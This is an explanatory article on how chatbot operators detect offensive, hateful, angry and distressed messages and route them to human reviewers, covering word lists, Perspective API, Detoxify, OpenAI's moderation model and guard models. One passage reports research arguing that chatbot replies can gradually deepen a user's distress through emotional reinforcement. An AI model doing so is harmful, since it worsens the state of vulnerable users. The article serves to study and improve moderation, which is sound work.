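# Automated detection of offensive, toxic and emotional content in chatbot conversations for human review

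## What is being detected, and how a flag is produced

Companies that run chatbots use software to search conversations for racist, abusive, angry or despairing messages. The software passes some of them to people, who read them and decide what to do. The practice grew out of content moderation on social media, where platforms had long scored posts and comments for abuse. Unlike a comment thread, a chatbot conversation is half written by a machine. Operators check both the person's messages, called *user turns*, and the chatbot's replies, called *model turns*.

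A large chatbot service receives too many messages for people to read them all. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). In July 2025 it was already processing 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*. At ten seconds per prompt, one person could read 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so reading just the prompts, without any replies, would take roughly 870,000 people every day.

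### An irritated customer and a racist joke

In an invented five-turn conversation, a shop's customer-service chatbot first tells a customer that the shop has closed their refund request because the receipt was missing. The customer replies that they have attached the receipt twice, and calls the chatbot a useless idiot. The chatbot apologises and asks for the receipt again. In turn 4, the customer gives up on the refund, types a joke whose point is that all members of a certain ethnic group are thieves, and asks the chatbot to repeat it. In turn 5, the chatbot declines, explaining that the joke calls a whole ethnic group thieves, and offers to reopen the refund request.

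In turn 2 the customer attacks the chatbot, and in turn 4 the customer asks for racist material. Most people would call both messages offensive, but software that finds one kind often misses the other. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, compared two detectors on about 1.5 million English user turns from 2023, when visitors to a public website were trying out and comparing chatbots. One detector was their own list of phrases typical of people who insult, threaten or pressure a chatbot. The other was the harassment and hate flags from OpenAI's moderation classifier. (A *classifier* is a program that assigns a text to a category, usually with a score between 0 and 1.) The two barely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

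Part of that gap is error, since only about 40 percent of the phrase list's hits were genuine. The target of the content helps explain the rest. Zeng and colleagues took 223 turns that OpenAI's classifier had flagged and the phrase list had not, and used a language model to identify whom the content was aimed at. The target was the chatbot in 8.1 percent of them. Most of the others were requests for toxic text, such as racist stories and jokes. An operator who counted those flags to measure how often users abuse its chatbot would therefore get a badly wrong answer.

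### Four kinds of content

*Offensive wording* is defined by vocabulary and tone, and includes swearing, slurs and insults. "That film was fucking brilliant" contains offensive wording but hurts nobody. Many tools classify such language as *toxicity*, a broad label whose definition varies from tool to tool. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* explains that Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, applies the label to comments that are "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This definition suits chatbot conversations less well than comment threads, because a chatbot will not leave the discussion.

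*Hate speech* is a narrower category that attacks people for a protected characteristic. OpenAI's guide to its moderation models lists race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. Under that guide, hateful content aimed at an unprotected group, such as chess players, counts as harassment. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) also distinguishes hate speech from personal attacks. An insult to one person, like the customer's "useless idiot", may have nothing to do with identity.

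*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) showed fairly early that offensive language is often not hate speech. The study collected about 25,000 tweets, each containing at least one term from a list of hateful words and phrases that internet users had compiled. At least three paid workers classified each tweet. The majority label was hate speech for 5 percent of the tweets and offensive but not hateful for 76 percent. Most of the rest were neither, and some were in the sample only because the list included words like "bird".

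Hate speech can also contain no offensive words. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, give the example of a sentence claiming that people's worth as human beings correlates directly with the melanin in their skin. The sentence contains no slur, names no group and sounds academic. *Latent Hatred* (2021) calls this implicit hate speech, meaning coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm or metaphor, that disparages a protected group. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's, and all five missed too much implicit hate speech.

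*Anger* or frustration is a state of the user, and a furious message can be harmless. "I have explained this FOUR TIMES and I want my money back TODAY" breaks no reasonable rule. Operators look for such messages because frustrated customers hang up, and a quick transfer to a human agent might keep them. Swearing is a poor guide to frustration. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) reports that a list of profanities, insults and negative words caught 1 percent of the frustrated conversations identified by hand on a deployed appointment-booking system.

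*Distress* covers signs that a person may be in crisis or at risk of self-harm. The message "Sorry to bother you, I just don't think I can do another week of this" is polite but may need urgent review. Such messages are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05 percent of messages, or one in 2,000, contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent.

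A flag for distress also has a different purpose from a flag for abuse. ChatGPT responds to distress with local crisis resources and encouragement to contact a professional or someone close, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may in rare cases notify the parent of possible acute distress. An operator that put distress and abuse in the same category could send a policy warning to someone who needed a helpline.

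One message can belong to several kinds at once. Turn 2 of the refund conversation is both angry and offensive. Turn 4 is hateful, but the customer may be more bored than angry by then.

### From score to reviewer

The process starts with numbers. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, among them harassment, hate, violence and a speaker's stated intent to harm themselves. None of the thirteen covers anger or ordinary swearing, so an operator interested in those needs another tool. For the refund conversation, a classifier of this type might produce the following (invented) scores:

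| Turn | Content | Harassment | Hate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, model | Notice that the refund request is closed | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2, user | Complaint with an insult | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 3, model | Apology and request for the receipt | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4, user | Racist joke and request to repeat it | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 5, model | Refusal that describes the joke | 0.12 | 0.56 |

Each score is the classifier's confidence that the text belongs in the category, not a measure of how bad the text is. A mild slur may score 0.95, and a vicious but indirect insult may score 0.30.

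The software flags a message when its score is above the *threshold*. A *flag* is the automated decision that a message or conversation may need attention. With a threshold of 0.5 for both categories, the software flags turns 2, 4 and 5. The flag on turn 5 is a common kind of mistake, since the chatbot responded as it should have. According to OpenAI's guide, a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the mistaken flag, but it also removes the flag on the insult in turn 2, leaving only turn 4 flagged.

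The software then attaches its labels and scores to the stored conversation. In this *tagged transcript*, turn 4 might carry the label "hate, 0.91". OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and suggests using them for logging, audit trails and human-review queues. A queue is the list of flagged conversations for a *reviewer* to check. The reviewer may be an employee, a contractor or, in a school, a teacher.

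Microsoft, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, describes several steps between the classifier and a human reviewer. Its software looks for patterns in a business customer's traffic: how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether repeated attempts suggest intent. A single insult such as "useless idiot" would count for little. By default, a language model then checks a sample of the flagged material, and an employee may take over if that check is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. According to Microsoft's privacy documentation, employees can open prompts and replies only when the system has flagged them or when they form part of a suspicious pattern.

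People have a larger role in the process OpenAI describes. Trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation by reading the surrounding exchange and considering the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation, or *escalate* it for a more detailed human review. These are the companies' own descriptions, and OpenAI's is mainly about violence, so a racist joke may well go through fewer steps.

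A reviewer who opened the refund conversation would probably dismiss turn 5 within seconds and see little concern in turn 2. For turn 4, the reviewer would have to decide how the shop's policy applies to a customer who requests a racist joke and doesn't get one. A careful reviewer might also notice that the customer still has no refund.

### What a flag on each side leads to

A flag on a user turn gives information about a person, and the operator's options are mostly things it can do to or for that person. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the model from responding, and bans accounts only in a very limited set of cases.

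A flag on a model turn concerns the product. If the chatbot had repeated the joke in turn 5, the shop would have told a customer a racist joke, and warning the customer would not have fixed that. The operator can withhold a reply if its score arrives in time. OpenAI's combined service returns a reply and its moderation scores together, but if the developer streams the reply to the screen as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the full text is available, which may be too late. Once the customer has seen the reply, the operator can only repair the product. For example, OpenAI retrained the model after finding that ChatGPT's replies to people in distress too often fell short.

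The two sides also need separate results because a single flag on the whole conversation would not distinguish a hateful request that was refused from an innocent question that received a racist answer. OpenAI's service reports on input and output separately.

Toxicity scores will also miss some bad model turns. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do You Feel Comfortable?* that a chatbot's replies can gradually deepen a user's distress through repeated emotional reinforcement, without using a single toxic word. If they are right, an operator that checks model turns only for slurs and threats will miss this harm.

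### Precision, recall and the two kinds of error

Detection software makes two kinds of error. It can leave a true case unflagged, which is a miss, or flag a harmless message, which is a false alarm. (Hartmann and colleagues call the results under-moderation and over-moderation.) Suppose that 100 messages include 10 of hate speech, and that the software flags 12:

| | Hate speech | Harmless | Total |
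| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that truly belong to the category: 8 of 12, or 67 percent.
- *Recall* is the share of true cases that the software flags: 8 of 10, or 80 percent.
- The *miss rate* is the share of true cases that it leaves unflagged: 2 of 10, or 20 percent. Recall and miss rate always add up to 100 percent.
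- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless messages that it flags: 4 of 90, or about 4 percent.

Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same four wrongly flagged messages. The false-alarm rate is those four as a share of all harmless messages, while precision falls as they make up a larger share of the flagged messages. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 4 percent when a third of the messages the reviewer sees are harmless, and that third grows as true cases become rarer. The table also treats it as settled which ten messages are hate speech, though people often disagree about that.

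Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a stricter setting, the software might flag only 6 of the 100 messages, 5 of them correctly. Precision rises to 83 percent and recall drops to 50 percent. The better setting depends on how much harm a miss could do, so an operator looking for suicidal users will accept many more false alarms than one looking for swearing. The Alan Turing Institute's *Toxicity Detection* notes that people with a stake in such a system often disagree about how to balance the two errors.

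Reported figures also depend on the category they describe. Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on their labelled tweets that had 91 percent precision and 90 percent recall across all three labels. For hate speech alone, precision was 44 percent and recall was 61 percent. This means that more than half of the tweets it labelled as hate speech were not hate speech, and it missed about four in ten of those that were.

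## Classifiers that score one message at a time

### Word lists

The simplest detector flags any message that contains an entry from a list of bad words. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) points out that such lists are easy to build and explain. When a user complains about a flag, the operator can name the word that caused it. Hatebase, the most popular list for hate speech, covers 95 languages.

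But a list takes no account of what the writer meant. Davidson and colleagues collected tweets using a list from Hatebase, and raters unanimously labeled just 1.3 percent of the matches as hate speech. Some of the other writers were quoting rap lyrics. Davidson and colleagues advise anyone who must use a list to keep it short and precise, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. The writer of one hateful tweet in the sample declared that people who weren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants had no right to be alive in the United States, but used no slur against any group. In the refund conversation, a list would probably catch "useless idiot" and miss the joke, because "thief" isn't a slur.

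Lists also go out of date, and adding new words doesn't fully solve the problem. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) looked for words that have picked up an insulting sense while keeping their ordinary one, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". They started from more than 20,000 entries in nine existing word collections and ended with 19 words, which have 73 neutral and 44 derogatory senses in total. An operator who adds "snowflake" to a list to catch the insult will also flag people talking about the weather.

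A word list made for one purpose can also do damage when used for another. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how the makers of C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, removed every document containing any word on a blocklist. The list, which includes the word "sex", was originally made to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A false alarm in autocomplete removes one suggestion, but in C4 it removed a whole document, and in a review queue it would waste a reviewer's time.

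### From ratings to a score

A *supervised classifier* learns from examples instead of using the list. People rate many messages, and a training program finds patterns in the text that predict the ratings. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe the method in unusual detail in *Ex Machina*, using comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages. Two of the three worked at Jigsaw, and Perspective API grew out of this collaboration.

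In a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia comments, only 0.9 percent, or about 340, were personal attacks. To get enough examples to learn from, the researchers added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9 percent of those were attacks. This is a sensible fix, but it made the share of attacks in the combined data roughly thirteen times that in the random sample.

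At least ten paid raters then judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment, with separate answers for attacks on the recipient, attacks on a third party and quoted attacks. Raters had to pass a ten-question test, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70 percent. Agreement was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which the researchers considered normal for the subject.

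The next step is to turn the ratings into labels. If seven of ten raters call a comment an attack, the usual approach takes the majority view and labels the comment 1. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the share of raters who saw an attack as the label, here 0.7, which preserves the disagreement.

For training, the software converts each comment into numbers. The best version counted short runs of characters, which helps with misspellings. The three-letter runs in "idiot" are *idi*, *dio* and *iot*, and the misspelling "idiiot" still contains two of them, whereas a count of whole words would treat it as a new word. The training program then adjusts the classifier to reduce its average error over all the comments. With *y* as the label and *p* as the classifier's score, the error on one comment is the cross-entropy:

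−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the label is 0.7, this error is smallest, at 0.61, when the score is also 0.7, and it rises to 0.93 at a score of 0.95. If the label is 1, the error keeps falling as the score approaches 1, from 0.36 at a score of 0.7 to 0.05 at 0.95. The choice of label therefore changes what the score means. A classifier trained on shares predicts the fraction of raters who would call the comment an attack, while one trained on majority labels predicts the probability that most of them would.

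Training on the share of raters who called a comment an attack worked better than training on the majority view, even for predicting the majority view. The best classifier reached an AUC of 96.6 percent, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment. Wulczyn and colleagues estimated that it was about as good as the pooled judgment of three raters. That is impressive for such a simple program, but three raters can all make the same mistake. In Davidson and colleagues' data, raters labelled a tweet objecting to the name "redskins" as hate speech, apparently because they skimmed it and noticed the word.

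Once trained, the classifier can score any new message in a fraction of a second. Developers give it one output for each category, so a message gets separate scores for insults and threats, for example. Newer classifiers use larger language models instead of character counts, but the rating, labelling and training steps are much the same.

Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately left the commenter's past behaviour and the surrounding discussion out of the classifier's input. Anyone could therefore test the classifier by typing in a sentence and seeing the score, and it could work on sites other than Wikipedia. Most later tools copied this design. Such a classifier scores turn 4 of the refund conversation without any information about turns 1 to 3.

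### Perspective API as the standard

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service that scored the toxicity of any text a developer sent it. Much of the field came to use its definition of toxicity. The API also scores severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language, and covers 18 languages. The identity attack score comes closest to measuring hate speech. An operator that tolerates swearing can ignore the profanity score and still use the threat score to flag messages.

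*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version trained on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. Many earlier language models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so misspellings, emojis and disguised words could easily cause errors. The new version works directly on bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and training determines how to group them. Across twelve languages, it did better on average than a model with a fixed vocabulary of 200,000 pieces, though slightly worse in English.

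*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. The paper reviews 241 research papers that used or studied the service. Researchers tested Perspective against other classifiers or human labels in 83 of them. They used it to grade language models in 61, to measure toxicity in online discussion in 50, and to filter training text in 29. The other 18 were critiques.

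According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and the company will not help users migrate directly to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone toxicity tool. An operator whose review queue still depends on Perspective scores has until the end of the month to replace them.

### What was wrong with the scores

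The 2026 review argues that Perspective was never fit to become so central to research. Much of the argument also applies to operators who use its scores to choose conversations for human review.

The labels didn't match the published definition, which requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to raters allowed either one to count alone. The classifier could then learn to give a high score to a rude joke that nobody would leave over. The requirement that a comment be likely to drive someone away is also doubtful. The review cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so at least some toxic content holds people's attention.

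Long messages pose a more practical problem. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 85 English words, and its published documentation did not mention the limit. This does little harm with short comments, but chatbot replies and complaints from frustrated customers are often much longer. If a customer wrote three polite paragraphs and ended with a racist insult, Perspective could return a low score because it had not processed the insult. An operator who knew about the limit could avoid this by scoring long messages in pieces.

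The scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised them against a test set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, but toxic messages are a small minority of most real traffic. Suppose that a score of 0.7 did mean a 70 percent chance of toxicity in the test set, which is odds of 7 to 3. If only one message in 100 is toxic, as with personal attacks on Wikipedia, the odds for a message with the same score drop to 7 to 297, or about a 2 percent chance. Researchers often used 0.7 as a threshold, and many did not report theirs.

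Jigsaw also retrained the model, sometimes without telling anyone. It had good reasons to, since slurs and coded language change, but users could not request an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for testing whether language models continue a text in a toxic way. The benchmark's creators had scored its prompts with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, the number labelled toxic, meaning a score above 0.5, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49 percent drop, but these counts give 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

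The change also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public ranking of language models, had scored different models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the old outputs of its 37 models, 13 models got a different toxicity result, which produced 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd on the same outputs. Similarly, an operator tracking abuse with Perspective might see its monthly count of toxic messages fall by nearly half even though its users' behavior hadn't changed.

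Hartmann and colleagues also criticise the many researchers who used a toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility without acknowledging that these differ from toxicity. When one group compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of incivility, the best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The review also describes the use of Perspective both to label training data for new systems and to evaluate those systems, which would reward a system for reproducing Perspective's mistakes.

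These criticisms of Perspective don't show that the alternatives were better. Jigsaw published model descriptions, data and evidence of the tool's failures, including high scores for harmless sentences that mentioned an identity. Hartmann and colleagues warn that Perspective's faults are well documented partly because of this openness, and that tools nobody can inspect may be worse. On tweets representative of a normal day on Twitter, Perspective detected hate speech poorly, but still better than academic models did.

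Those tweets come from *HateDay* (2024), which examined the 50 tweets with the highest hatefulness scores for each country and language in its dataset. On average, 32 percent of them were offensive but not hateful. A reviewer looking for hate speech who started at the top of the list would spend about a third of the time on tweets that were only offensive.

### Detoxify

Detoxify is a free, open-source set of toxicity classifiers that an operator can run on its own computers. Unitary, a content-moderation company, trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions. The original model scores messages for toxic, severely toxic and obscene language, threats, insults and identity-based hate. A second model is designed to reduce bias, and a third covers seven languages. According to Unitary's *Detoxify*, the original model's average AUC on the first competition's test was 0.986, close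 to the winning entry's 0.989.

Because the training data came from Jigsaw, the classifiers also learned Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. The rating scale that Unitary reproduces combines rudeness with being "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion" or stop sharing your views, so the mismatch that Hartmann and colleagues describe may not affect all of Jigsaw's data equally.

Despite their high AUC, Detoxify's models depend crudely on certain words. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, Detoxify's developers report that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7 percent for toxicity, but only 0.05 percent without the word "stupid". A student who typed that sentence to a homework chatbot would trigger a flag at almost any threshold. The developers also warn that the models are likely to fail on kinds of abuse that differ from their training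 examples. Word lists have much the same weaknesses, but their flags are easier to explain to the person flagged.

An operator that runs the software locally and keeps its copy of the model should not be affected if the model is retrained without notice. It still needs to record where the copy came from because, according to Unitary, the versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from those in Unitary's own software library.

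### OpenAI's moderation model

OpenAI has offered a moderation service since 2022, and it is now an obvious candidate to replace Perspective because it is free within certain rate limits. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built an early version. Harmful messages were rare, as they were for the Wikipedia researchers, so the team used *active learning*, in which software selects the unlabelled messages likely to be most useful and people label those next.

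The current version dates from September 2024 and builds on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main language models. The company published a fuller account of it in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which gives a test result for each of the thirteen categories:

| Category | What it covers | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | Harassing language towards any target | 0.832 |
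| Harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | 0.637 |
| Hate | Hate based on a protected characteristic | 0.790 |
| Hate/threatening | Hate that includes violence or serious harm to the group | 0.711 |
| Self-harm | Promotion or depiction of self-harm | 0.841 |
| Self-harm/intent | A speaker's own self-harm or intention to self-harm | 0.826 |
| Self-harm/instructions | Encouragement of self-harm, or advice on how to do it | 0.673 |
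| Violence | Death, violence or physical injury | 0.875 |
| Violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | 0.822 |
| Sexual | Content meant to arouse, or promotion of sexual services | 0.950 |
| Sexual/minors | Sexual content involving someone under 18 | 0.872 |
| Illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts | 0.747 |
| Illicit/violent | The same with violence or obtaining a weapon | 0.725 |

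Racist text belongs mainly under hate, and threats against a group belong under hate/threatening. Insults belong under harassment, which covers language toward "any target", a phrase broad enough to include a chatbot. The hate and harassment categories work only on text, so the model can't assess a racist image for hate.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly a classifier's average precision from the strictest threshold to the loosest. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a random one scores about the category's prevalence in the test set. The 0.790 for hate is therefore far better than chance if hate was rare in the test set, but less impressive if it was common. It does not mean that 79 percent of hate flags are correct. An operator would have to check a sample of flags to find the precision at its own threshold.

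The weakest result is 0.637, for threatening harassment, and threats are among the messages an operator would least want to miss.

The tests are also old. OpenAI ran them for the September 2024 release, although the information sheet is from June 2026, and notes that they don't cover newer datasets or models. The public datasets it names are tweets, posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, Reddit comments and Jigsaw's toxic comments. OpenAI says it also trains and tests on text from its own services, but the published figures come only from public data. They therefore give little indication of how well the model finds racist remarks in a customer-service chat.

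OpenAI acknowledges that the model may be biased against some demographic groups. To reduce this bias in an earlier version, it added 69,000 artificial sentences to the training data that paired the same insult with either a group or an object, such as "black blanket". This also improved detection, raising the average AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. But when Hartmann and colleagues audited commercial services in 2025, an earlier OpenAI model, like its competitors, still tended to flag people who were arguing against hate speech.

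The scores have a clearer meaning than Perspective's did. OpenAI says in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that it adjusted them to reflect the probability that a text violates the relevant policy. Each category has its own score, and the scores need not add up to 1. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film scored 0.86 for violence, which was flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which was not. The guide does not list the thresholds for these flags. An operator that wants to control the balance between misses and false alarms has to set its own thresholds.

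The guide warns that custom thresholds may need adjusting because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, although the 2024 announcement promised scores that would be much more consistent from one model to the next. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues object that developers reach the service through a single name, "omni-moderation-latest", behind which the model can change, but OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page also lists "omni-moderation-2024-09-26". An operator that wants comparable figures from month to month should use the dated name and store it with each score. This works only as long as OpenAI keeps that version available.

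The lack of a category for anger is hard to work around. Lowering the harassment threshold would mostly flag milder insults, and many frustrated customers don't insult anyone. In OpenAI's list, self-harm/intent comes closest to describing the user's state of mind, but it covers only one kind of distress. OpenAI sets the list, so an operator can't add a fourteenth category, such as one for customers who are about to give up. Perspective's standard attributes and Detoxify's labels don't include anger either.

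## Language models that judge a message against a written policy

A *guard model* is a language model that receives the rules as text, together with the message to check. In principle, an operator could add a new category, such as customers who are about to give up, just by writing a definition, but it is less certain that the model would follow it.

### How a guard produces a score

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described the design that most later guards follow. For each check, software assembles a prompt from four parts: an instruction to check either the user or the chatbot, a numbered list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required answer format. The guard then generates an answer whose first line must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories.

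The score comes from that first word. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. The software uses the probability of "unsafe", such as 0.83, as the message's score. An operator can get a separate score for hate by putting only the hate category in the prompt.

This works only if the guard ignores categories that the prompt leaves out, so the Meta researchers altered some training examples by deleting the category that the message violated and changing the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers to stop the guard from memorising them.

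Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a guard that checks one policy at a time and must begin its answer with "Yes" (a violation) or "No". In its simplest form, the score is:

P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

The division removes any probability the model gave to other words. The full formula has two more settings for smoothing the scores, which Google left at neutral values in its tests.

One guard can check both sides of a conversation. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the prompt for checking a user turn must leave out the chatbot's reply, while the prompt for checking a model turn includes the user's message as context. ShieldGemma's rules for user turns also cover messages that seek hateful text, so in the refund conversation the customer would break the hate rule twice, by telling the joke and by asking the chatbot to repeat it.

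### A racism policy and a borderline message

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that OpenAI trained to apply whatever policy it receives. It recommends instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short examples close to the boundary. An invented policy for the shop might read:

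| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | Judge only the last user message. Answer "violation", "allowed" or "review", with the rules that apply and one sentence of explanation. |
| Definition | A protected group is people who share a race, ethnicity, nationality or religion. |
| R1, violation | The message insults a protected group or claims that its members share a bad trait, such as dishonesty. |
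| R2, violation | The message asks the chatbot to write or repeat something that breaks R1. |
| S1, allowed | The message reports a racist remark in order to complain or ask about it. |
| S2, allowed | The message complains about what particular employees did, even if it mentions their nationality. |
| Unclear cases | If a violation and an exception could both apply, answer "review". |
| Examples | "People from that country all cheat": violation, R1. "Your driver told me people like me steal": allowed, S1. |

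Now suppose a customer writes: "Can I have someone local this time? Whenever one of your foreign agents handles my refund, the money vanishes."

The right answer under this policy is "review", citing R1 and S2. R1 might apply, since the message suggests that agents are dishonest or incompetent because they are foreign. But it never quite claims this, and "foreign" is not a single nationality. S2 might apply if two or three agents really did lose the refund. R2 doesn't apply because the customer isn't asking for racist text, and S1 doesn't apply because the customer isn't reporting anyone else's remark. A useful explanation would be that the customer links the missing money to the agents' being foreign but may be describing real events.

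A guard that can answer only "Yes" or "No" does not have that option. If it gave "Yes" a probability of 0.54 and "No" 0.36, the score would be 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.60. The software would flag the message at a threshold of 0.5 and pass it at 0.7. The operator could also change the result by editing the rules. Adding "or implies" to R1 should raise the score, and extending S2 to whole teams should lower it.

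A written policy will always leave some cases unclear. ShieldGemma's hate policy prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) points out that this leaves the status of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves, ambiguous. The shop's policy is also unclear about them.

Two models can also apply the same rules differently. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several general-purpose models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Google's Gemma 4 often labelled a post rude when Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe. In those cases, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. The two models could easily disagree in the same way about the message about foreign agents.

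### Guards with fixed categories

Most guards come with their makers' categories, which they learned in training:

| Guard | Maker and year | Parameters (billions) | Answer | Where racist text belongs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, 2025 | 12 | Safe or unsafe, with category codes | Hate |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI, 2024 | 7 | Harmful or not | No separate category |
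| ShieldGemma | Google, 2024 | 2, 9 or 27 | Yes or no for each policy | Hate speech |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category | Unethical acts |

These are still the versions in use in late 2026. Meta's documentation lists Llama Guard 4 as its latest safeguard model, and *TRACE* (2026), a comparison from August, tests the same generations of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard. *TRACE* also tests a newer guard, YuFeng-XGuard, which explains its answers and accepts custom categories.

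The categories matter for human review. Llama Guard 4 has fourteen, including elections and intellectual property, but none for ordinary insults, so "useless idiot" would probably pass as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) puts hate speech under "Unethical Acts" with insults, offensive language and defamation, among other things, so an operator could not use that label to count racist messages. ShieldGemma separates hate speech, harassment and profanity, which suits human review better. None of these guards has a category for anger.

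Some guards detect refusals, which solves the problem of the mistaken flag on turn 5, where the chatbot declined to repeat the joke. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a single model that checks for harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, and Qwen3Guard also reports whether a reply is a refusal. The operator could use that label to send refusals to the back of the review queue.

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", is for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. To create it, the Qwen team trained a strict model and a lenient one and gave the label to examples on which they disagreed. Strict mode treats controversial messages as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real messages to a chatbot, the largest version's F1 was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another benchmark, Aegis, it was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose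 mode. The better mode differed because the people who labelled the two benchmarks had different standards for what counts as unsafe. The team's headline average of 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but an operator with one stream of messages has to choose a single mode.

Test results for Llama Guard conflict even more. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard 4 passed only 64 percent of harmless messages, against 92 percent for WildGuard. Llama Guard 4's false-alarm rate of about 36 percent would overwhelm a review team. But in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), it passed 93 percent of a different set of harmless messages, and WildGuard passed fewer. Because results depend so much on the test set, trying the guards on a few hundred of the operator's own conversations is a better guide than a published ranking.

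A guard can also classify messages accurately but give them unreliable scores. *Safety Reconstructed* ranks WildGuard and Qwen3Guard among the strongest classifiers, but lower on the Brier score, the average squared difference between a guard's score and the correct label (1 or 0). An operator that sets its own threshold needs reliable scores too.

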